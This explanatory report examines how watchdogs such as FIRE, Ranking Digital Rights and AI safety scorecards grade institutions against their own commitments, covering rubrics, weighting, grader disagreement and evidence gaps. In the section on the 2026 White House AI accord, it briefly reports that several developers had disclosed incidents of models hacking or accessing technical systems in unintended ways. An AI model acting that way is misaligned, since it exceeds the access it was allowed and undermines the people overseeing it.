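# What makes watchdogs that score institutions against their own stated commitments effective

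## What commitment watchdogs do and how a score can change an institution

A commitment watchdog is an outside organisation that publicly checks whether institutions do what they said they would do, usually publishing the result as a score, grade or ranking. For example, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group, reads the written rules of nearly 500 colleges and rates most of the colleges green, yellow or red. Florida State University had adopted the University of Chicago's principles on free expression at the urging of the state's governor, but it lacked FIRE's green light and still had rules on bias, offensive language, demeaning behaviour and inappropriate email. According to The College Fix's *Florida State dumps policies on bias, offensive language, demeaning behavior, inappropriate email*, the university dropped those rules and got the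 rating, and a FIRE officer praised its "active efforts to earn this designation".

FIRE had no power to order any of this. Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane's *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* defines accountability as a relationship in which some actors have the right to hold others to a set of standards, judge whether they have met them, and impose sanctions if they have not. A regulator has all three rights by law. A commitment watchdog only judges, and nobody appointed it to do so. Any penalty for a bad score comes from someone else, such as a court or an applicant who goes elsewhere.

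Auditors and certifiers also differ from watchdogs in that they work with the institution's agreement. A company hires its auditor, often because the law requires it, and opens its internal records. A certifier waits for an institution to apply, checks it against the certifier's own standard and grants a label that it can later withdraw. A watchdog doesn't need an invitation, so it can grade institutions that don't want to be graded, but it mostly has to work from public documents. FIRE comes close to acting as a certifier when it advises universities on how to reach a green light, though it rates them whether or not they ask.

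### Own promises and outside standards

A stated commitment is a public promise by an institution about its own rules or conduct, whether voluntary or required by law. A watchdog that grades an institution against such a promise is using an own-promise standard. For example, Dartmouth College had a bias protocol from 2013 under which, as FIRE described it, students could report one another for offences as minor as "joke telling" and "stereotyping", and administrators could then investigate and discipline those reported. *Dartmouth ranks highest in Ivy League for free speech* (The Dartmouth, 2025) quotes FIRE as saying it told the college that the protocol was inconsistent with Dartmouth's stated commitment to free expression. A college can respond to such a criticism by denying the conflict, changing the protocol or giving up the commitment, but it can hardly object that free expression is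 someone else's value.

An outside standard is a norm set by others, such as constitutional law, human rights principles or the judgement of experts. An institution judged against one can also reply that it never accepted the norm. Grant and Keohane hold that accountability presupposes general recognition that both the standards and the parties' authority are legitimate. Using the institution's own promises as the standard settles much of the argument about standards, since the institution published them itself, but it does not establish the watchdog's authority to judge.

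The own-promise standard has a serious defect, though, because it favors institutions that promise little. Suppose one company promises ten safety measures and carries out eight, while a competitor promises two and carries out both. They score 80% and 100% against their own promises, but 80% and 20% against an outside list of the same ten measures. A watchdog that used only the first method would encourage every company to promise less.

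FIRE partly addresses this by putting colleges that openly rank other values above free speech into a separate "warning" category, which held eight schools in the count that The Washington Times (2025) reported. Such a college does not get a red-light rating, but applicants learn that it has not promised free speech.

Most real scorecards mix the two standards, both in their indicators (single questions that a grader can answer from evidence, usually with yes, partly or no) and in their rubric (the full set of indicators, with the rules for scoring and weighting them). FIRE's separate college rankings, which also draw on what students say about their campus, show how much the weights matter. FIRE's *Methodology 2026* gives 3 points for endorsing the Chicago principles or something close to them, 3 for an official position of institutional neutrality, and between minus 10 and plus 5 for the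 traffic-light rating of the written rules. A yellow light subtracts 5 points, so a university with yellow-light rules scores plus 1 on this part of the rubric if it has made both declarations and minus 5 if it has made neither. The credit for making promises more than offsets the penalty for rules that fall short of them. There is a case for crediting declarations, since critics can quote them later, but the total doesn't measure how well a university keeps its promises.

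The newest scorecards grade frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies make many of their promises in safety frameworks, documents they write and publish to explain how they will assess severe risks from their models and what they will do at each level of risk. Much of the evidence on whether they keep those promises is in system cards, reports the companies also write and publish with their models to describe their tests and safeguards.

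The table below compares FIRE's campus ratings with three other scorecards. Ranking Digital Rights scores technology companies on how they treat users' privacy and freedom of expression, and its *Our Theory of Change* describes its indicators as "high but achievable standards". Animal-welfare groups run cage-free egg trackers, which follow food companies' pledges to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which outside experts grade AI developers.

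| Scorecard | Own-promise part | Outside-standard part |
|---|---|---|
| FIRE's campus speech ratings | Private colleges answer for the free speech they promised | First Amendment law supplies the measure of free speech |
| Ranking Digital Rights | Researchers can test a company's conduct against its published policies | Indicators for transparency and users' rights |
| Cage-free egg trackers | The company's own pledge and deadline | A common definition of "cage-free"; pressure on companies with no pledge |
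| AI Safety Index | Developers' safety frameworks and other public commitments | Experts' judgement of what adequate safety requires |

The egg trackers come closest to judging institutions only by their own promises. The campus ratings are unusual because, for a private college, the two standards depend on each other. The College Fix's report on Florida State notes that the University of Miami, a private college, owes its students only what it has promised them. When a private college promises free speech, FIRE uses constitutional law to interpret the promise, probably more strictly than some colleges intended.

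### Five routes from a score to a change

#### Embarrassment at inconsistency

In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink gave the name "accountability politics" to the tactic of holding powerful actors to policies or principles they have already endorsed. One of their examples is the Helsinki Accords of 1975. The Soviet government signed the accords, and dissidents then quoted the human rights clauses back at it.

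Jon Elster's *Alchemies of the Mind* (1997) suggests why a powerful actor might mind being scored against its own commitments. People who justify themselves face a "consistency constraint", because others (and they themselves) think worse of them if their justifications contradict each other. They also face an "imperfection constraint", meaning that a justification that fits the speaker's interest too neatly convinces nobody. Even someone with purely selfish aims may therefore have to argue from principle and then stick to it, an effect Elster called the civilizing force of hypocrisy.

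Elster's evidence comes from people arguing in constitutional assemblies, so applying it to companies and universities takes some extrapolation, which seems fair as long as the people who speak for the institution are the ones embarrassed. Damele's *Argumentative Hypocrisy and Constituent Debates* describes Elster's comparison of the Philadelphia convention of 1787, which met in secret, with the French assembly of 1789 to 1791, which met in public. An audience made it harder for speakers to back down from a principle they had stated, but it also encouraged demagoguery and overbidding. Similarly, corporate pledges are harder to drop when they are public, and some public pledges were never realistic.

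Damele's material from the Italian constituent assembly of 1946 and 1947 includes an example of how to escape the constraint. Christian Democrats wanted the constitution to call marriage indissoluble, and the left and some liberals did not. The negotiators dropped the word and described the family as a "natural society", a phrase that each party could read in its own way. Nobody can show that a speaker has contradicted a phrase that vague. Embarrassment therefore works only if the promise is definite enough to break, the institution's leaders care about the audience's opinion, and they would find it more awkward to withdraw the promise than to keep it.

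Some withdrawals are honest changes of mind, and a watchdog that treats every withdrawal as hypocrisy will lose credibility. Elster, quoted by Damele, gives two signs of a genuine change. The speaker either openly disavows the old view and tries to remedy earlier decisions, or accepts an argument that runs against their own interest. Elster did not think either sign was infallible.

#### Comparison with rivals

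A ranking can change an institution even if the people who work there feel no shame about their rank. Espeland and Sauder (2009), in *Rating the Rankings*, report that most educators at American universities criticise the methods of the annual *U.S. News & World Report* lists and resent their influence. But they cannot ignore how a change in rank affects applications and the opinions of alumni and employers. Reactions on campus range from champagne and bonuses to emergency meetings and fear for jobs. Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Global Performance Indicators*, make a similar case about indexes that rate governments. They argue that the most important source of an index's influence is recurrent comparison, which keeps governments worried about their reputation.

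A single report therefore has little effect, and the institutions on the list need to compete for the same students, staff or customers. They also need to be able to change their standing. If every company gets a D, or if a better grade would take ten years to earn, managers gain little by trying to improve.

In *Rankings and Reactivity*, Espeland and Sauder (2007) analyse a drawback of comparison they call "reactivity", in which people change what they do because someone is measuring them. The law schools they studied responded by redirecting money and effort and by gaming the numbers. The most common way to game a commitment watchdog's score is paper compliance, in which an institution changes its wording enough to raise its score but doesn't change its conduct.

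#### Help for insiders

Sometimes people inside the institution already want the change but lack an argument or a plan. The College Fix's *Tired of getting dinged by FIRE* quotes a Louisiana Tech spokesperson describing such a case in a state university system with nine member institutions. The system's president contacted FIRE to ask why eight of the nine had yellow or red lights, and FIRE explained its rating system and what had lowered the ratings. In January 2024, the system's general counsel began working with FIRE, and through the system's internal policy processes, on what the system could legally change.

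A bare grade would have been of little use to that lawyer, who needed to know which rules were at fault. Ranking Digital Rights similarly describes its index as a roadmap and its methodology as a tool that companies can use to plan changes. The route also depends on luck, since there must be a sympathetic insider with enough authority (a system president plainly has it). The watchdog's effect is also hard to judge, because an insider who already wanted the change might have managed it anyway.

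#### Information for buyers and investors

Ranking Digital Rights expects investors to use its index when doing due diligence, talking with companies and deciding which shares to hold. It expects companies to improve their policies to keep investors' confidence. A rating of universities can create similar pressure through applicants.

This route has the most demanding conditions. The buyer has to see the score before choosing, care about the promise, learn something new from the score and have somewhere else to go. Then enough buyers have to act on the score for the lost business to outweigh the cost of keeping the promise. A user whose friends are all on one social network has nowhere else to go, however bad the network's grade. Large investors meet more of the conditions than ordinary customers, though they may care about a broken promise only as a sign of financial or legal risk.

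#### Evidence for courts and lawmakers

A watchdog's records can also help people who have the power to force institutions to act, such as policymakers and courts. Ranking Digital Rights counts policymakers among its users and says that companies sometimes change their policies to pre-empt regulation, so a credible threat of a law may be enough. In court, a published promise matters only if some rule gives it legal force, which may be true of a private college's promises to its students. In either setting, the record has to withstand scrutiny from opponents, so it needs dated copies of the promise and a scoring method that they could repeat with the same result.

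Embarrassment is the only one of the five routes that always requires a promise, though courts sometimes require one too. Rivals, insiders and investors can respond to a score based entirely on an outside standard, so a watchdog that relies mainly on these three groups has less reason to score institutions only against their promises.

### Four levels of success

The lowest level of success is a reply from the institution, which may dispute the grade or ask how to improve it. The Louisiana president's call to FIRE was this kind of success, and it came before any rule had changed.

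The next level is a documented policy change, a dated change to the institution's written rules that anyone can confirm by comparing the old and new texts. Florida State reached this level, and many other colleges appear to have done so too, since the Sun-Gazette (2026) reports that the number of green-light schools rose from 8 to 76 over 20 years.

A change in conduct ranks above that, and a good written rule is weak evidence of it. The Dartmouth reports that police arrested 89 people at a pro-Palestinian protest at Dartmouth on May 1, 2024. Eight weeks later, FIRE announced its top rating, a green light, for the college (FIRE, 2025). The two events are compatible, since the rating covers written policy and arrests at a protest need not violate a speech code. But a student who wanted to know how the college treats protesters would have learned little from the rating. Ilya Shapiro of the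 Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, told The Washington Times that colleges' policies on paper "have been improving for years" and that the problem is uneven or absent enforcement.

The last level is attribution, which means evidence that the watchdog produced the change. It applies to all the other levels, because a reply, a new rule or a new practice can each have another cause. For example, a comment in the Free Speech Center's *New FIRE study finds record low number of restrictive campus speech codes* credits the recent improvement to pressure from state legislatures, the re-election of Donald Trump, and the federal investigations, lawsuits and shifts in research funding that followed. Attribution is also uncertain at Florida State, because Florida's governor had been pressing for free-speech commitments before the university earned the green light. The before-and-after texts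 cannot show how much of the revision was due to him and how much to FIRE.

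## Choosing a promise and turning it into a grade

Most institutions make more promises than a watchdog could grade, and many are useless for grading. For example, no event would clearly disprove a company's claim that it takes safety seriously. A scorable promise names who will act, describes an act that an outsider could observe, and sets a date. Without a name, each signatory can leave the work to the others. Without an observable act, the grader has to judge intentions. Without a date, a company that has done nothing can always say it hasn't finished yet.

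Someone inside the institution should also have the authority to carry out the promise. A grader can score a promise without knowing whether such a person exists, but then the score probably won't lead to much change. If a lecturer rather than the system's president had called FIRE about Louisiana's ratings, the call would probably have led only to an explanation.

A grader can run the test by writing the failing verdict before the deadline. For example, "On January 1, 2027, Company X had no external auditor" will be either true or false, and a contract with an auditor would settle which. If the grader can't write such a sentence without adding conditions the company never agreed to, the promise can't be scored as it stands.

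### The White House accord and its deadlines

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*.) The accord is two pages long, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should establish if they train and deploy frontier models:

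- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks that the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and sees that the company fixes any problems

The accord does well on authority because its signatories included the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, who can get an auditor hired just by asking. It does fairly well on names, but the September reports list xAI and the December ones list SpaceX. Both are Elon Musk's companies, so a grader has to decide early whose board and models count. Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker and might argue that some of the lines were never meant for it.

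The September text had no dates, and most of its lines describe arrangements that outsiders can't see. A single confirmed incident would be enough to fail a company on one line, under which companies should ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. But Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed such incidents before they signed, and deducting points for every disclosure would reward companies that keep quiet.

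Graders should also work from the signed text, since press reports can misquote it. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, quotes this line as forbidding models to hack systems "in intended ways", presumably a misprint.

The dates came on December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments from the White House statement, and the table shows the test applied to each.

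| Commitment | Deadline | What would show failure | Can a company fail it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | December 31, 2026 | No such team exists | Hardly, if it can relabel existing safety staff |
| Hire an external auditor | December 31, 2026 | No contract with an outside auditor | Yes |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | December 31, 2026 | No public announcement | Yes, but a thin roadmap passes |
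| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | January 31, 2027 | No written standards | In principle, but the company sets the standards and holds the evidence |
| Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | January 31, 2027 | Proof that nobody tried | Hardly |

The auditor line is the best of the five, because a company either has a contract on December 31 or doesn't. But Stan points out that the line sets no date for the auditors to finish, so a contract for a narrow review in 2028 would meet the deadline. The roadmap is the only line that can't be met without producing public evidence, because it requires an announcement.

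The last line is the weakest. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" by the end of January. If the committee doesn't meet, the company can still say that it aimed to have it meet. The wording may have an innocent explanation, because executives can't order independent directors to meet. But they could have promised to request a meeting and publish its date. Graders can still record whether each committee met, as long as they don't describe a missed meeting as a broken promise.

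Setting dates also changed what the companies had promised. In September they promised to ensure that models don't hack other systems. Now they have to announce, by the end of December, a process for introducing controls meant to ensure this. The December promise is much easier to score but worth much less, which is a common trade-off. A watchdog that picks only promises that are easy to score will grade announcements and procedures instead of results. It should probably keep the original promise on hacking and mark it "cannot tell" where there isn't enough evidence.

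Reports differ on whether the deadlines are binding. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them binding but adds that the repercussions for missing them, if any, are unknown. Stan calls the pledges voluntary, and Duball reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism in September, when Trump described the accord as "morally binding". The difference affects what happens after a failure but not the scoring, because a company can break a dated voluntary promise as clearly as a legal duty.

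### The Dumfries House Principles

A day after the White House set its dates, King Charles presented ten principles for AI at Buckingham Palace. They cover some of the same subjects as the accord but fail nearly every part of the test. LaCasse quotes one aim, that developers will build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", and mentions others on human control, fairness, prudence and dignity. None of these describes an act that observers could tell a company had failed to do by a given date. According to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), the principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system.

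It isn't clear who made the promise. LaCasse refers to signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, says the document has no list of signatories and that the companies agreed the principles alongside people from government, universities and charities. A watchdog would have to resolve this before grading anyone.

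The principles may still help critics, as the Helsinki Accords helped Soviet dissidents. If a company that helped draft the Dumfries principles refuses to publish a safety test, a critic can ask how the refusal fits with transparency by design. That argument suits a letter or a press release, but a numerical grade on "human dignity" would mostly reflect the grader's opinion of the company.

### Turning eight commitments into 30 indicators

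Many promises fall between the auditor deadline and the Dumfries principles in how specific they are, and a watchdog can score some of them if it first makes them more specific. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, does this for eight commitments that companies made to the Biden White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. Except where noted, the figures here come from the version published in 2025 conference proceedings.

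The commitments took up three pages and did not specify what would count as keeping them. Wang and colleagues first split each one into two to seven indicators, using verbatim excerpts so that no company could say the graders had invented its promise. For instance, they made four indicators from a sentence that commits the companies "generally" to several things, including empowering trust and safety teams and protecting children. The full list is below.

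| Commitment | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its flaws) | 3 |
| Sharing information about risks with governments and other companies | 4 |
| Security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) | 3 |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 |
| Watermarks or other marks of origin on AI-generated audio and images | 4 |
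| Public reporting on capabilities, limits and risks | 7 |
| Research on risks to society | 4 |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 |

The authors then set a rule for each indicator. For example, a company counts as empowering its trust and safety team if it explicitly identifies such a team and its documents indicate that the team has adequate resources, authority to deal with risks, or both. Only Google and Inflection passed. The authors wrote these rules gradually, as disagreements between graders came up. This is understandable in a first attempt, but a watchdog that grades every year should settle its rules before it looks at the evidence, or companies will suspect that it chose them to fit the result.

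For evidence, they gathered documents that the companies had published up to December 31, 2024, such as technical reports, blog posts and safety frameworks, and excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis. They supplemented a manual search with an AI search tool, which they queried for each company and indicator, and checked the links it returned. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

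A company gets 1 for an indicator if the search found enough published documentation to show that it had done what the excerpt describes, and 0 otherwise. Missing evidence counts the same as evidence of failure. Two authors independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each, and the whole group settled the disagreements. A company's grade is the percentage of the 30 indicators that it satisfied.

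#### What they found

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the rest. The authors think the earliest signatories' business practices fit the commitments better. Large companies may also publish more documents, which would raise their scores under this method whether or not their conduct was better.

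The published abstract gives the average company score as 54% and the results section gives 53.3%, but the scores listed in that section average 52.5%. An earlier version by Wang and colleagues gives 52%. The two-point difference is unimportant, but a watchdog that publishes inconsistent figures gives every low-scoring company an easy way to dispute its grade.

Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 at zero. (The results section gives 22.9%, which can't be right. Three companies satisfied two of the three indicators, and the other two that scored can have satisfied only one each, for a total of 8 out of 48, or 17%.) The abstract calls this "systemically poor performance", but the scoring rule doesn't support that. The 11 companies scored zero because they hadn't published enough about how they protect their weights, and some of them may protect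 them well.

#### Should silence count as failure?

Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against thieves. By requiring publication anyway, Wang and colleagues added an outside standard to a scorecard that appears to grade companies only on their own promises. They defend the requirement on the grounds that the commitments were public and prominent, and that the companies had spoken in favour of transparency. They also observe that each security indicator was met by at least one company, so it must be possible to publish something without helping thieves.

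Under this rule, graders also don't have to guess what happens inside a company, and the company can raise its score by publishing a document it already has. The main drawback is that readers will take a zero to mean a broken promise. A watchdog can prevent most of this misunderstanding by using separate marks for "evidence that the company kept it", "evidence that the company broke it" and "no evidence", even if the last two earn the same number of points.

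The restriction to companies' own documents creates the opposite problem by making it hard for a company to lose points for bad conduct. The authors say they credited constructive steps even where a company's other behaviour contradicted them. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-protection organisations, although the authors note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They did reject some claims. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find security flaws, but got no point because it didn't specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

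A grader also needs a rule for promises that don't apply to a company. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, many of them because they make no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark. Suppose a company scored 11 out of 30, and four of those points were for indicators that didn't apply to it. Dropping those four indicators would leave it with 7 out of 26, lowering its score from 37% to 27%. For weight security, companies that largely don't develop models could get zero, even though the paper concedes that the commitment made little sense for them. Dropping inapplicable indicators from both the points and the total would have treated the two cases alike.

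Their other stated limits mostly concern the promises. A yes-or-no score loses detail, the search could not be exhaustive, and some wording was so broad that they question whether such high-level commitments are meaningful. They recommend that future commitments specify a goal and what evidence would show completion, fit the companies that sign them, and require public reports, perhaps six months after signing. Such reports could also help establish whether the promises changed what companies did, which the scores can't show. By these standards, the December deadlines improve on the 2023 promises mainly because they have dates.

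### How weights can reverse a ranking

Counting every indicator equally gives the most weight to whichever promise the graders split into the most indicators. Public reporting has seven indicators in the rubric and makes up 23% of the grade, while rewards for outsiders who report flaws have two and make up 7%. If the eight commitments counted equally, each would make up 12.5%.

The choice can decide who wins. Alder and Birch are two invented companies, graded here on three of the eight commitments.

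| | Indicators | Alder (invented) | Birch (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reporting | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Score if every indicator counts equally** | 12 | 67% | 58% |
| **Score if every commitment counts equally** | | 44% | 70% |

Alder satisfies 8 of 12 indicators and Birch 7, so Alder wins the first count. For the second, the grader averages each company's percentages for the three commitments. Alder's are 100, 33 and 0, for an average of 44. Birch's are 43, 67 and 100, for an average of 70, so Birch wins the second count even though neither company's conduct has changed.

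Neither method is correct in general. Weighting by indicator makes sense if each indicator represents a similar amount of work or safety, which is seldom true. Weighting by commitment depends on the drafters having divided the promises sensibly. Some watchdogs use expert judgement to set the weights, which is reasonable but brings in an outside standard. Whichever method it chooses, a watchdog should fix the weights before it sees the scores, then recalculate the ranking under a few alternatives. If Alder and Birch change places, it should report that instead of announcing a winner.

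### How far graders disagree

Weights may get more attention than they deserve, because graders often disagree about the underlying facts. *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), by Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon, compares six agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters for investors. The correlation between two agencies' ratings of the same companies averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 means the ratings move together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

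The researchers then sorted the agencies' indicators into common categories to find out where the disagreement came from. Differences in weights explained only 6% of it. Differences in scope, meaning which subjects an agency covered, explained 38%, and the remaining 56% came from agencies measuring the same subject differently. They also found signs of a halo effect, in which an agency's overall view of a company influenced its marks in particular categories.

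Graders can still disagree when a watchdog asks a narrow question, such as whether a company hired an auditor by a certain day, though they should disagree less than ESG agencies, which judge very broad qualities. In Wang and colleagues' study, two graders used the same excerpts and the same kind of evidence, and they initially agreed on 363 of 480 scores, or 75.6%. The researchers call this substantial agreement. But roughly half of all the final scores were 1s, so two people marking at random in the same proportions would have agreed about half the time. The graders therefore got about halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

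The graders disagreed on 117 scores, about seven per company, and each indicator is worth 3.3 points. The top four companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, are each one indicator apart, so their order might have changed if the group had settled two or three disputes differently. The gap between Frontier Model Forum members and the other companies is about ten indicators, which is much less likely to be due to grading disagreements.

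This is a reason not to give a company a single precise grade, or at least not to give only that. A grade of 83.3% implies more precision than the evidence has, and a broad band would reflect the evidence better. The watchdog should publish the score for each indicator with its source, as Wang and colleagues did, so that a company can dispute a particular score and a reader who cares only about security can ignore the rest. To limit the halo effect, each grader can score one indicator for every company instead of one company on every indicator.

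### Companies that promise nothing

Apple would have avoided its 13.3% score by not signing. xAI has no score because it was not among the 16 signatories, though it signed the separate commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024. A scorecard based only on the 2026 accord could leave out companies in the same way. Microsoft and Amazon signed the 2023 commitments and helped draft the Dumfries principles, but they are not among the accord's six signatories. If Meta hired its auditor a month late and Amazon never hired one, Meta would lose marks and Amazon would not be scored.

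The simplest remedy is to put companies that make no promise in their own category, as FIRE does with its "warning" colleges. They should appear in the same table as everyone else, with "no promise" in place of a grade, because a company left out of the table gets no criticism. This works only if readers think "no promise" is worse than a poor grade. Some won't, and a company's lawyers may well prefer "no promise" to a poor grade.

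The other remedy is a minimum outside standard, a short list of things that the watchdog checks at every company regardless of what the company has promised. The watchdog can then record separately whether a company promised to hire an external auditor and whether it has one. If two companies have no auditor and only one of them promised to hire one, the scorecard shows that only that company broke its word, but also that the other is no safer. If Amazon hired an auditor without having promised to, it would get credit for that.

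The usual objection to an outside standard is that the company never accepted it. This objection is weaker if the watchdog takes its list from promises that most of the company's competitors have made, since the company then has to explain why it should do less than they do. Laws that hold developers to their own published safety frameworks may provide part of such a list. The list should stay short, because each addition makes the scorecard depend more on the watchdog's own views about safety and less on what the companies said.

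Both remedies deal with companies that make no promise, but they do little about vague promises. A watchdog that marks down broken promises but ignores vague ones gives companies a reason to write "aim to" wherever they can. It could therefore publish a separate mark for how many of a company's promises are definite enough to be broken. The promise about the auditor would raise that mark, while the one about the board meeting would raise it only if the company deleted "aim to".

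## Getting evidence the institution holds: digital rights rankings

A watchdog can usually read a company's promise on its website, but the evidence of whether the company keeps it tends to stay inside the company. For example, Telefónica, Telenor and Vodafone have promised to push back on government network shutdown orders they consider inappropriate. To check this, a grader would need the orders, the companies' replies and some record of what happened next. According to Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2026), only three of the 12 large telecom companies it covers (MTN, Telefónica and Telenor) publish any figures on how often they comply with shutdown orders, and those figures are incomplete. Vodafone publishes none, so an outsider can't tell how often it objects.

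The table below lists the main ways round this problem.

| Method | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Read public documents | Statements that anyone can check and quote | The company chooses what to publish |
| Count silence as failure | A reason for the company to publish more | Readers mistake a zero for a broken promise |
| Send a questionnaire | Details that the company never thought to publish | The company can ignore it or answer vaguely |
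| Send draft findings for comment | Corrections, and documents the graders missed | The company may lobby for a better grade |
| Use leaks and whistleblowers | Facts the company wants to hide | They arrive by chance, and the source takes a risk |
| Test the product | Evidence of what the product does | Tests can't reveal internal decisions |
| Place assessors inside the company | Internal records, staff and unreleased products | The company decides who comes in and on what terms |

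Only leaks and tests produce evidence that the company hasn't agreed to give. Tests work fairly well for telecom companies, because outsiders can see when a network goes down. Access Now, a digital rights group, and its partners counted 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025. A grader can compare such a count with a company's own figures, and can question a company that reports no shutdown orders from a country where its network was down for a week. But the count can't show whether the company objected before it complied, as Telefónica, Telenor and Vodafone promised to do.

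A leak can show that, but it can't be the basis of an annual scorecard, because a company whose staff are willing to talk would look worse than one whose staff are afraid to. It is probably better for the watchdog to treat a leak as a lead, ask the company about it, and publish whatever it can confirm, but keep this separate from the grades.

Questionnaires are more regular. The AI Safety Index, for example, sends one to AI developers. The answers are most useful if the developer agrees to publish them.

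### How Ranking Digital Rights grades a company

Ranking Digital Rights reads public documents, gives no points when a company discloses nothing, and sends companies its draft findings. It also avoids much of the difficulty of getting evidence by asking questions it can answer from documents. Outsiders can't easily find out how a company treats shutdown orders, but they can find out whether it publishes the number it receives. The drawback is that the score mostly measures openness, so a company that openly described bad practices could outscore one that behaved well and said little.

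Rebecca MacKinnon, a writer and internet freedom activist, founded Ranking Digital Rights in 2013, after her book *Consent of the Networked* warned that nobody was holding the companies and governments that run the internet to account. According to Ranking Digital Rights (2025), the first standards took two years to develop, and the first index, in November 2015, covered eight technology and eight telecom companies. MacKinnon based the standards on international human rights norms rather than the companies' own promises. The index has three parts, on freedom of expression, privacy, and governance. The organisation called the last part "commitment" until 2017, when it changed the name because it wanted companies to show that they had made a commitment and had the oversight to carry it out.

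Each indicator states something a company should do, and researchers score it by answering narrower questions called elements. The 2017 index had 35 indicators. The current one has 58, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights Index*, and its elements cover more than 300 aspects of company policy.

Ranking Digital Rights' *2020 Research Process* sets out how more than 30 researchers produced that year's edition:

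1. One researcher checks the previous year's answers against the company's current policies and answers any new questions.
2. Another researcher checks the work.
3. Staff settle the differences.
4. Each company sees its preliminary results and can comment.
5. Staff decide whether the comments justify a change.
6. Staff compare the answers to each indicator across all companies, to make sure that researchers applied it consistently.
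7. Staff assign final scores and compare them with the previous year's.

A full answer to an element earns 100 points and a partial one 50. An element scores zero if researchers found nothing on the company's website ("no disclosure found") or if the company has published something on the subject but doesn't tell users what the element asks ("no"). Elements that don't apply to a company are left out of the calculation. If the answers to an indicator's four elements are yes, partial, no disclosure found and not applicable, the company scores 50, the average of the first three.

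MacKinnon told DW Akademie (2018) that companies are vague about what they do with personal data because "people won't be pleased with what they learn", which would be a reason to be suspicious of their silence about it. This explanation is more convincing for advertising than for security.

The organisation makes no allowance for national law either. If a government forbids a company to publish something, the company still scores zero, and the accompanying report explains why. This keeps the scores comparable, but some companies lose points for things they can't change.

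#### What the comment stage does

Sending a company its draft results is partly a check on errors. Companies can also use this stage to identify policies they could easily disclose or improve, as Gutermuth (2018) points out in *Scaling research and impacting change*. Because the index counts only public information, a company can't raise its score by privately assuring the researchers that it has a good procedure. It has to publish the procedure, so users and critics can read it too. A watchdog that accepts confidential answers gives up this advantage.

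Researchers count only what a company has published before a cut-off date, because otherwise they could never finish, so scores can be out of date when they appear. The index published in June 2026 graded policies in force on August 31, 2025, and it gave MTN points for belonging to an industry human rights initiative that the company had left before the score was published.

### Improvement, then stagnation

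Ranking Digital Rights reported in 2018 that 17 of the 22 companies it had graded the year before had made improvements, and MacKinnon told DW Akademie that many of these were "in direct response" to the previous evaluation. An independent evaluator interviewed 12 company representatives that summer. According to the organisation's *Our Impact*, eight confirmed that their companies had made changes to fit the indicators better. Their accounts are better evidence of the index's influence than a rise in scores, but the sample is small, and people who agree to be interviewed may think better of the index than their colleagues do.

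The next year 19 of 22 companies improved, but few of the 24 in the index scored above 50%. Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive summary* (2019) lists new privacy laws in the European Union and elsewhere as another cause of many of the changes. In 2020 the organisation added indicators on targeted advertising and algorithms, and most companies' scores fell because the test was harder.

The 2025 edition covered 14 large digital platforms, and again none scored above 50%. Microsoft came first with 50%, the same as in 2022. X, formerly Twitter, fell from first place to seventh, the largest decline in the index's history. Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2025) describes how the company eliminated its human rights team, published no transparency report (figures on matters such as government demands for user data) in 2022 or 2023, and removed many of the reports Twitter had published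 since 2011. The organisation concluded that American technology companies were stagnating and in some cases retreating.

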